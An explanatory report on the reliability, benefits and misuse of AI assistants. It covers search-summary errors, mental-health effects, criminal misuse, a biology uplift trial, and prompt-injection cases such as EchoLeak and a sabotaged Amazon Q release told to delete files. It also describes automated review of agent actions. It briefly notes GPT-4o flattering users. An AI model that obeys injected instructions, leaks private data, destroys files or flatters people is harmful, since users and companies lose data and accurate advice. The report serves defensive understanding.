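In April 2026, The New York Times published tests that Oumi, an AI company, had run on Google's AI Overviews. Oumi used SimpleQA, a public set of 4,326 factual questions, each with one short answer. The summaries were right about 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved them to Gemini 3. But in the later test, more than half of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them.

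Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. OpenAI built the set from questions its own models tended to get wrong, so the error rate for everyday searches is probably below 9%. It may be higher than 9% for questions without a single short answer, such as what to do about a symptom.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. Where Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet (a passage lifted from a web page), the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. Only 11% of the AI Overviews and 7% of the snippets included a safeguard such as advice to see a doctor. A parent who read only the top answer could have come away with different advice from a parent who read both, though the inconsistency does not show which answer was wrong.

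Most people do not read much further than the AI summary in their search results. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to results pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one, and they clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. This was not an experiment, and Google may show summaries for questions that need less reading anyway. But the 1% figure does not depend on the comparison, and it means hardly anyone would have discovered a summary's errors by checking its sources.

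The largest study of assistants' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. They collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, before the release of GPT-5. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

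At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attribution, were the most common, affecting 31%. Major inaccuracies appeared in 20%. In one case, ChatGPT still named Francis as pope weeks after his death. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

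The study found major inaccuracies in one answer out of five, less than half the 45% often quoted as the share of news answers that are wrong. The journalists who judged the answers knew the stories well, and they had reason to be strict about attribution because the assistants were using their own organisations' work. The questions were about current events, where a model without a good search result falls back on old training data. These conditions don't excuse that error rate, though ordinary readers would probably have caught fewer errors.

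The BBC had run a smaller version of the study a few months earlier, in which 51% of answers had significant problems. In the BBC's part of the later study, the figure was 37%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages apply to mid-2025 and are not a guide to the products' current error rates. In BBC polling published with the study, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

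### Users in distress

OpenAI estimated in an October 2025 post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to about 1.2 million people for suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 for psychosis or mania. At the same rates, the numbers among today's 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million and 840,000.

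OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and count because they are so rare. If the system wrongly flagged even one user in a thousand, false alarms would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. The system will also miss people who never state their intentions.

Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that 3.8 million American adults, or about 1.5%, made a suicide plan in 2022. A service with hundreds of millions of users will include many such people even if it has no effect on them. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are in distress, particularly at night or when they have nobody else to tell. The weekly ChatGPT rate and the yearly American rate cover different periods and populations, so comparing them cannot show whether users are better or worse off than others.

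The best-known experiment only partly separates the effects of chatbot use from differences among users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The trial also had no comparison group that didn't use the chatbot.

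A chatbot could worsen some users' mental health, for instance by agreeing with a delusion, and the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users increased that worry. Individual cases can provide evidence of such harm that population rates cannot. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility. Conversation logs can show what the chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened if it had replied differently.

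The model's replies are easier to measure and are under the developer's control. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3, 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI estimated that the update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met those standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. The remaining 9% applies to hard cases, so it cannot simply be multiplied by 1.2 million people. Because this was the default model, free users received the improvement automatically, as they will any later decline.

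### Measured benefits

Many people who ask a free chatbot about their health have no easy alternative. In early 2026 OpenAI reported that about seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT took place outside normal clinic hours. This is evidence of demand, but research on whether the answers help is mixed.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, often a search engine. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in under 35% and chose the right level of care no more often than the control group. Users left out important details and could not tell the models'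 good suggestions from their bad ones. The study used GPT-4o and other older models, so newer ones may do better, especially if they ask more questions. But a high score on a medical test is not enough to show that free access improves people's decisions.

The results are better for a chatbot built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, or at high risk of one. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression, and symptoms of anxiety by 31% among users with anxiety. Both improved more than in a control group on a waiting list. This is good news for people who cannot get a therapist, but it is weaker evidence for general assistants, because the researchers had trained Therabot on therapy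 dialogues written for the purpose and staff watched its messages for signs of danger.

Built-in assistants can also catch other people's mistakes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, added a tool based on GPT-4o to its patient record software to check clinicians' decisions in the background and warn them about possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared nearly 40,000 visits with and without the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by independent doctors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly. The tool's users were trained clinicians who had the patient in the room and could ignore a bad warning, while someone reading an AI summary on a phone has to judge it alone.

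## Misuse through free and anonymous accounts

A free tier suits people who want a model's help in doing harm. Their accounts have no bank card attached, so investigators have less to trace. They can also run many accounts at the same time and open another if the developer bans one.

If a fraudster keeps 100 accounts running and the developer bans each one after two days on average, the fraudster needs 1,500 new accounts a month. These would cost $12,000 on ChatGPT's $8 Go plan but nothing on the free tier, where the fraudster would only have to register them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes groups that have automated bulk registration, exploit free trials of premium plans, and pool accounts from several developers so that one ban hardly interrupts them. Pooling can also hide each person's pattern of use from safety monitoring.

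Charging for access helps less than one might expect from the $12,000, because criminals often pay with someone else's money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes networks of fake accounts set up with stolen credit cards. In another case, hackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the payment trail leads to that company, not the hackers.

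Free users still leave evidence, because the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer can log prompts, block requests and close accounts, but it can't do this once someone has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords. Users also reveal details about themselves in their prompts. One told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Developers can use such details to recognise returning users.

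### Grok's image editing on X

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into Musk's social network, X. On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos that could undress people or put them in sexual positions, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Anyone who wanted to abuse the feature could find plenty of other people's photos on X, and Grok posted the altered images there publicly. Early on, Musk reposted generated images of himself and others in bikinis.

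The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had publicly posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between December 29 and January 8, or 190 a minute. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images Grok had posted and classified them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised.

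With a sample this large, chance could move the total by only about 1% either way, but the definition of "sexualised" matters far more. The researchers counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, and they did not examine the original photos or prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. The 3 million may therefore include images of people who asked to see themselves in a bikini, but the sample leaves out any images that Grok made without posting them on X.

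The group also estimated that 23,338 of the images appeared to show children, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. That corresponds to only 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. If the AI classifier wrongly flagged one image in a thousand and nobody corrected the mistakes, about 20 of the 101 would be wrong. Even the low end of these figures would mean more than a thousand such images a day.

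X limited the feature to paying subscribers on January 9. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to announce blocks on Grok, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the situation "disgusting" and "shameful", according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. On January 14, X added technical restrictions on editing photos to undress people.

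It is unclear whether charging reduced the abuse, because the campaign group's count stops the day before the change. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images and undress people. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app still did so even after January 14. A working paywall would probably have deterred people who were joining in a craze, and it would have linked the remaining users to a payment record. The effect would depend on whether a few accounts made most of the images or many accounts made one or two each, which the sample does not show. The January 14 limits restricted what Grok would do, so they applied to subscribers as well.

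### What developers find

Outsiders could count the photos posted on X because they were public. But most misuse takes place in private conversations, and the public learns about it mainly from developers' threat reports. Anthropic's September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and gives unusually detailed information about the accounts involved. The table shows some of these cases.

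| Misuse | Accounts | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and phishing pages aimed at Iranians | Free accounts, spread over 16 one-person organisations | Number of victims unknown |
| Fake dating apps | Access bought from resellers | 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Copying Claude's abilities into Alibaba's Qwen models | Thousands of fake accounts, some using virtual payment cards | 151 million exchanges in May to July 2026 |
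| Surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | One subscriber | About 25 million SIM cards |
| Platform giving virus researchers access from blocked countries | Resellers and fake accounts, later subscriptions under new identities | Dozens of researchers |

Only the first case ran on free accounts, but this does not mean that free accounts are safer, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they "aren't typical misuse". People who build a surveillance system need more from a model than a free plan usually gives, while routine scams may be quite different.

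Nearly all the activity used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Giving free users a weaker model therefore does not prevent serious misuse, though it can limit how much help they get. A researcher planning risky bird flu experiments had to use Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because safety classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. In the Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but refused less reliably when individual requests looked harmless.

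Bans often delayed users only briefly. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's operators quickly moved their traffic to a second. The operator of the virus research platform returned within days of a ban in May. Its users also kept reaching Claude through partners offering zero data retention, an agreement not to store prompts and replies, which leaves investigators less to examine. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm. In Mali, a ban came too late to have much effect because the finished system runs on local models and no longer depends on Claude.

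OpenAI's recent reports describe more ordinary crime and propaganda. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI banned the network's accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In October, OpenAI closed accounts belonging to a Russian influence campaign that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Closing them would not have stopped the centre's local employees. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees had written much of what the centre published, apparently without knowing whom they were working for.

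Google's May report likewise found that attackers mostly use AI as everyone else does, to research things and fix problems. This similarity makes misuse harder to spot, since a scammer polishing an email looks much like a salesperson doing the same. Propagandists had asked Gemini for articles and other material, but Google Threat Intelligence Group had not found that material in circulation.

### What they miss

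Nobody can work out the total amount of misuse from these reports. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tooling such as writing malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic had banned more accounts than that, but picked these because it knew enough about them to study their techniques. People who did something elaborate are probably over-represented, and those Anthropic never noticed are missing. A higher number next year could mean more misuse or better detection.

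Some misuse comes to light only through evidence from outside the developer's own service. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp. Google found criminals planning to use a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and believes they developed it with AI, though probably not with Gemini. It inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, including an invented severity score, rather than from any AI service's logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers seldom stay on one platform and sometimes use several models, so each developer may see only part of their activity.

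Developers could estimate how many misuse operations they miss by comparing those their monitoring finds with those outsiders report. For example, if monitoring finds 200 operations and outsiders report 50, including 10 that monitoring also found, then monitoring caught a fifth of the reported operations. If it catches the same share of all operations, there are about 1,000, and the developer knows of 240. The real total would probably be higher, since careful operators tend to avoid both being detected by monitoring and being reported by outsiders.

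### Many users or one

Fraud and abusive images are high-volume misuse. The harm is roughly proportional to the number of people involved and how much each produces, so a measure that stops 90% of the activity prevents about 90% of the harm. The dating apps needed 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and every account Anthropic closed made that volume harder to sustain.

Single-user misuse needs only one capable person. A biological weapon is the usual example, but Mali's surveillance system also fits, because one subscriber built it even though it watches millions of people. If n people attempt something of this kind and each has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

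1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A barrier that turned away 900 of them at random would cut it to about 10%. But a subscription fee or a tedious sign-up mostly turns away people who were not very serious. If those 900 had no chance of success and the other 100 had a 1% chance each, the barrier would leave the risk at 63%.

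Fees and usage limits are therefore a sensible response to scams but a poor one to weapons, where the developer has to block the dangerous ability itself or reserve it for users whose identity it has checked. The largest cyberattacks used to need a skilled team, but this is changing. In one theft that Anthropic describes, criminals used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Google warned in September that AI was giving attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

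### A trial with novices

The risk of misuse by individual users depends heavily on whether a chatbot can make an unskilled person capable of causing harm. If it can't, free access mainly helps people who were already dangerous, and there are few of them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Both groups worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came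 from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so AI made no significant difference to the main result. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 79.7% to 62.5%. The AI group also got further into the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling.

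The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice, much like the users in the British experiment on medical advice. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, which makes sense because the work depends on steady hands and on knowing what healthy cells look like.

The lack of a significant difference is weak reassurance because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so finishing would not have shown that they could make a virus on their own. The trial did not test how much AI helps trained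 biologists, who can judge a model's suggestions.

The AI group used models with the safety classifiers switched off, so in that respect it had more help than the public gets. But those models are now old. GPT-5 arrived only partway through the trial, and most participants' work relied on its predecessors and rivals such as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says its tests clearly placed Opus 4 well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. The trial doesn't show how the same novices would do with GPT-6 Luna, the free model rated "High capability" in biology.

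## Assistants connected to email, documents and code

The fraudsters and hackers described so far typed their own prompts. When an assistant can read its user's email and files, an attacker may not need an account with the developer, because they can write an email or file that the assistant will read while working for an innocent user.

An assistant connected to an employee's work account inherits the employee's permissions, so it can usually open whatever the employee can, including folders that someone shared with the whole company by mistake. The effort of searching used to protect these files. An assistant can search thousands of documents in seconds, so anyone on the staff may now be able to find a forgotten salary list by asking one question.

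### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an assistant reads, so that it follows them as if its user had given them. It works because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the body of a stranger's email as one stream of text, and has to work out from context which parts to follow. Training makes models better at this, but they have no firm boundary between commands and data like the one in a well-built database.

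An attacker can steal information this way only if the assistant can read private data, also reads content written by strangers, and has some way to send data out. Willison (2025), who had already seen such attacks in a dozen products, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden text telling the assistant to find the company's contract prices and send them to the supplier. The theft fails if the assistant never reads the email, cannot open the contracts, or has no way to send the prices.

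| What the designer removes | What an attacker can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Cause false answers, or misuse any tool the assistant controls | Help with their own email and files |
| Content from strangers | Little, unless they take over a colleague's account and write from there | Summaries of incoming email, and web search |
| Channels for sending data out | Mislead the user, or damage files if the assistant can edit them | Automatic replies, web browsing and links to outside services |

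Most people want a connected assistant for the things in the right-hand column, so designers usually restrict all three a little instead of removing any. Outgoing channels are particularly hard to close because data can leave in ways that don't look like sending, such as when the assistant visits a web address or a picture loads automatically.

Sabotage requires fewer capabilities than theft. An assistant that reads a stranger's text and can delete files can do serious damage even if it has no way to send data out.

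### Two faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs, a security group, found a flaw they called EchoLeak, which let an outsider make Copilot leak data by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the flaw exposed anything in Copilot's context, which is the material available to the assistant when it writes a reply.

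The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past three of Microsoft's defences: a filter for injected instructions, a step that removes links from replies, and a list of approved sites. The data left through a Microsoft service that was on the list. Each defence made theft harder, but none fully stopped strangers' content from reaching the assistant or data from getting out.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on June 11. The flaw was open for about four months after Microsoft knew of it, and for an unknown time before that. Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The case study found no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak in a real attack, though victims would have had little to notice because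 the attack requires no click.

Companies can label an email confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, which is a rule about what software may do with labelled material. In early 2026, a bug caused Copilot Chat to summarise some of these emails anyway, with no attacker involved. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes. Sent emails often quote the messages they answer, so the bug probably exposed incoming text too.

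Customers began reporting the problem on January 21, and Microsoft started rolling out a fix in early February, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. So the fault lasted at least a week and a half, and longer if it began before anyone noticed. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* describes the fix as a configuration update.

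The main harm from the Copilot bug was that Copilot processed material a company had set it to exclude. *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, says that the bug led to privacy breaches, but Copilot would normally have shown the summary to someone who could already open the email, because Sent and Drafts are folders in the user's own mailbox. The processing can still be serious for a law firm that has promised its clients not to put their correspondence through AI, and a summary pasted into another document may lose its confidential label.

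Better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the label fault, but working labels could have limited an attack like EchoLeak, because Copilot can't leak an email it can't open. A company that relies on labels loses some protection against attackers whenever the labels silently stop working. Administrators can check for this by keeping a dummy email with a confidential label and regularly asking the assistant what the email contains.

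### A malicious update to Amazon's coding assistant

Coding assistants often have wider permissions than office assistants. They run commands on a programmer's computer, which may store the access keys for a company's cloud account.

In July 2025 an intruder exploited a badly configured part of Amazon's build system to alter the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The intruder added instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the altered version as an official release of the extension, which had nearly a million installations. About a week later, after outside researchers had warned about the release, Amazon withdrew it, replaced the exposed credentials and published a clean version. Amazon said that an error in the added code had stopped the instructions from running and that no customer had lost anything.

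The number of people exposed was smaller than the number of installations, because only those who received the update that week had the altered version. They were exposed just by keeping their software up to date. The intruder didn't need to steal data or get anyone to open a suspicious file, because the instructions came with the assistant itself. If the code had worked, the damage would have depended on each programmer's permissions, and someone who let the assistant run commands without asking could have lost a great deal.

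### Is AI-written code worse?

AI may also write worse code, and more of it than anyone can check properly. This is a more ordinary worry than sabotaged assistants, which most programmers will never install.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per programmer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging accepts it. The average active programmer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

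The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, but the number of reversals rose because there were more changes overall. He et al. estimate that reversals per programmer grew about 1.4-fold, while all pull requests per programmer grew 1.8-fold.

People checked the code less as the volume grew:

| Share of pull requests | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
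| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

This makes the reversals less reassuring, because people can only reverse mistakes they notice. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. They also chose a favourable case, a company with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in new projects, but in older code the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant.

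Evidence is mixed on whether AI tools gradually make code worse. A paper by He and colleagues cites their earlier study of open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, which found that work sped up in the short term but code grew more complex in the long term. It also cites an experiment by others in which programmers who took over code written with AI found it no harder to develop further than code written without it.

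The fall in human review may be partly due to who uses AI most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 AI organisations. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that showed signs of it. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few very productive people whose work gets little review. The analysis could detect only AI use that left traces, so some of the code it counted as human-written was probably AI-written.

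Endor Labs, a security company with a commercial interest in the result, tested whether Claude Fable 5 could repair vulnerabilities in real code without breaking it. Using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, Fable 5 passed 59.8% of the functional tests but only 19.0% of the security tests. A programmer who checks only that the program still works would therefore accept many failed repairs. The benchmark doesn't measure how often Fable 5 adds new vulnerabilities to code that had none.

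Code review also protects against prompt injection. If hidden instructions in a web page or borrowed code lead an assistant to add harmful code, the reviewer may be the last person able to catch it before it reaches customers. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and the typical reviewer was giving twice as many of these approvals as before.

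### What a 1% success rate means

Anthropic publishes prompt-injection test results alongside its models. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan, which tests AI security. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the card, gives an attack success rate of 0.41% in coding, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Testers had 200 attempts at each scenario and could adapt their attacks as they went.

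An attack success rate like 0.41% can be a share of attempts or a share of scenarios, and anyone comparing system cards needs to know which. If one attempt in 244 succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 56% chance of getting through at least once. If the attacker instead breaks one scenario in 244 after making 200 attempts at each, the model is very robust.

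The chance that at least one attack succeeds grows with the number of attempts and with the number of attackers. The table treats the attempts as independent.

| Attempts | At 1% per attempt | At 0.1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. A model that cuts the success rate to 0.1% raises that number to 693, which is a real obstacle for someone writing emails by hand but a small one for someone who has automated the job.

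Real attack attempts are not independent, as Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded, or 57.1% with safeguards. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% after about eight tries. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to break than others, and trying again on a hard one achieves little.

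So the table overstates the danger to any one well-defended user. This is less reassuring for a developer with millions of users, because an attacker who fails against one user can try another. If an attacker sends one malicious email to each of 100,000 mailboxes, and each email has a 1% chance of success, an average of 1,000 will succeed, whether or not the attempts are independent.

Resistance depends as much on the setting as on the model. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards. A browser exposes a model to far more text from strangers, which is one reason Anthropic released its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, gradually. Newer models are improving, and Anthropic reports better resistance for Claude Sonnet 5 than for Sonnet 4.6. But readers can infer little about an office assistant from Claude's resistance rate in a coding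 test, and nothing about a product that runs on another company's model.

### Agents that work while the user is away

In July 2025, OpenAI launched an agent that could use websites and connected apps on behalf of ChatGPT users. According to VentureBeat, it asked for confirmation before sending emails or submitting forms, and during sensitive tasks a "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive. Fourteen months later, OpenAI launched a product whose main selling point is that it keeps working without the user.

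OpenAI launched Dots on September 29. Each dot is an always-on agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra, with its own cloud computer and browser and access to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). It can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems. When the user is away, it looks through the connected apps for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's example of a tester whose dot noticed an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it once he approved.

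OpenAI first offered Dots to subscribers on its most expensive plans. On December 2 it extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan and to Europe, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and American Plus users can let ChatGPT make purchases that they approve. OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address so that users can forward messages to it. Unless OpenAI limits who can write to that address, strangers will also be able to send text directly to the agent.

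Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that the unprompted background research is read-only. A dot doing this research can't delete an email or pay a bill, which rules out much of the possible damage. But injected instructions get in through reading, and EchoLeak stole data from an assistant that was only answering questions. Dots also carry context between conversations, so text a dot reads overnight could influence what it does with wider permissions the next morning.

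OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes protections added for that stage: a separate workspace for each dot, rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. A new activity view also lets users stop or redirect tasks running in the background. However, people use Dots largely so that they don't have to watch these tasks, and the view helps only if they look at it in time.

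### What the safeguards cost

Approval prompts are the simplest safeguard. The assistant prepares an action and waits for the user to accept it. For an occasional invoice or purchase, this takes a few seconds and can prevent an expensive mistake.

Approving actions takes much more of the user's time when an agent takes thousands of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from OpenAI's own use of Codex, its coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. The other 720 would each interrupt the user. At ten seconds per prompt, the user would spend two hours answering them, and would have to stay at the computer while the agent worked.

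Some users avoid these prompts by switching to Codex's "Full Access" mode, which removes the restrictions altogether. Others keep the prompts but stop reading them carefully, as Gomes and McPeak observe of Cursor users in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The makers of Codex and Cursor both sell an automated alternative, so they have a reason to stress the problem. But it is plausible, because if 99 prompts out of 100 are harmless, clicking "yes" without reading is nearly always the right answer.

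OpenAI's alternative, Auto-review, gives the decision to a separate AI agent. In the example, the agent approves 713 of the 720 actions. After the seven rejections, Codex finds a safer way to continue in four cases and asks the user in the other three. According to Trębacz and colleagues, sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often than with manual approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the kinds of action the agent should block, including sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords and causing irreversible damage.

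Auto-review clearly saves time, but the example doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused. Trębacz and colleagues claim only that it catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped. The reviewing agent is also a language model, so text that misleads the first agent might mislead it too. Still, Auto-review should be compared with what users really do. An imperfect automatic reviewer is safer than Full Access, and may be safer than a person tired from answering hundreds of prompts in a day.

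Restricted modes require fewer decisions because they limit what the agent can reach. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it must ask before connecting to the network. This closes the main outgoing channel unless the user agrees to open it. The network restriction also blocks routine work, such as downloading a software library, and Trębacz and colleagues say that the restrictions often make long background sessions impossible.

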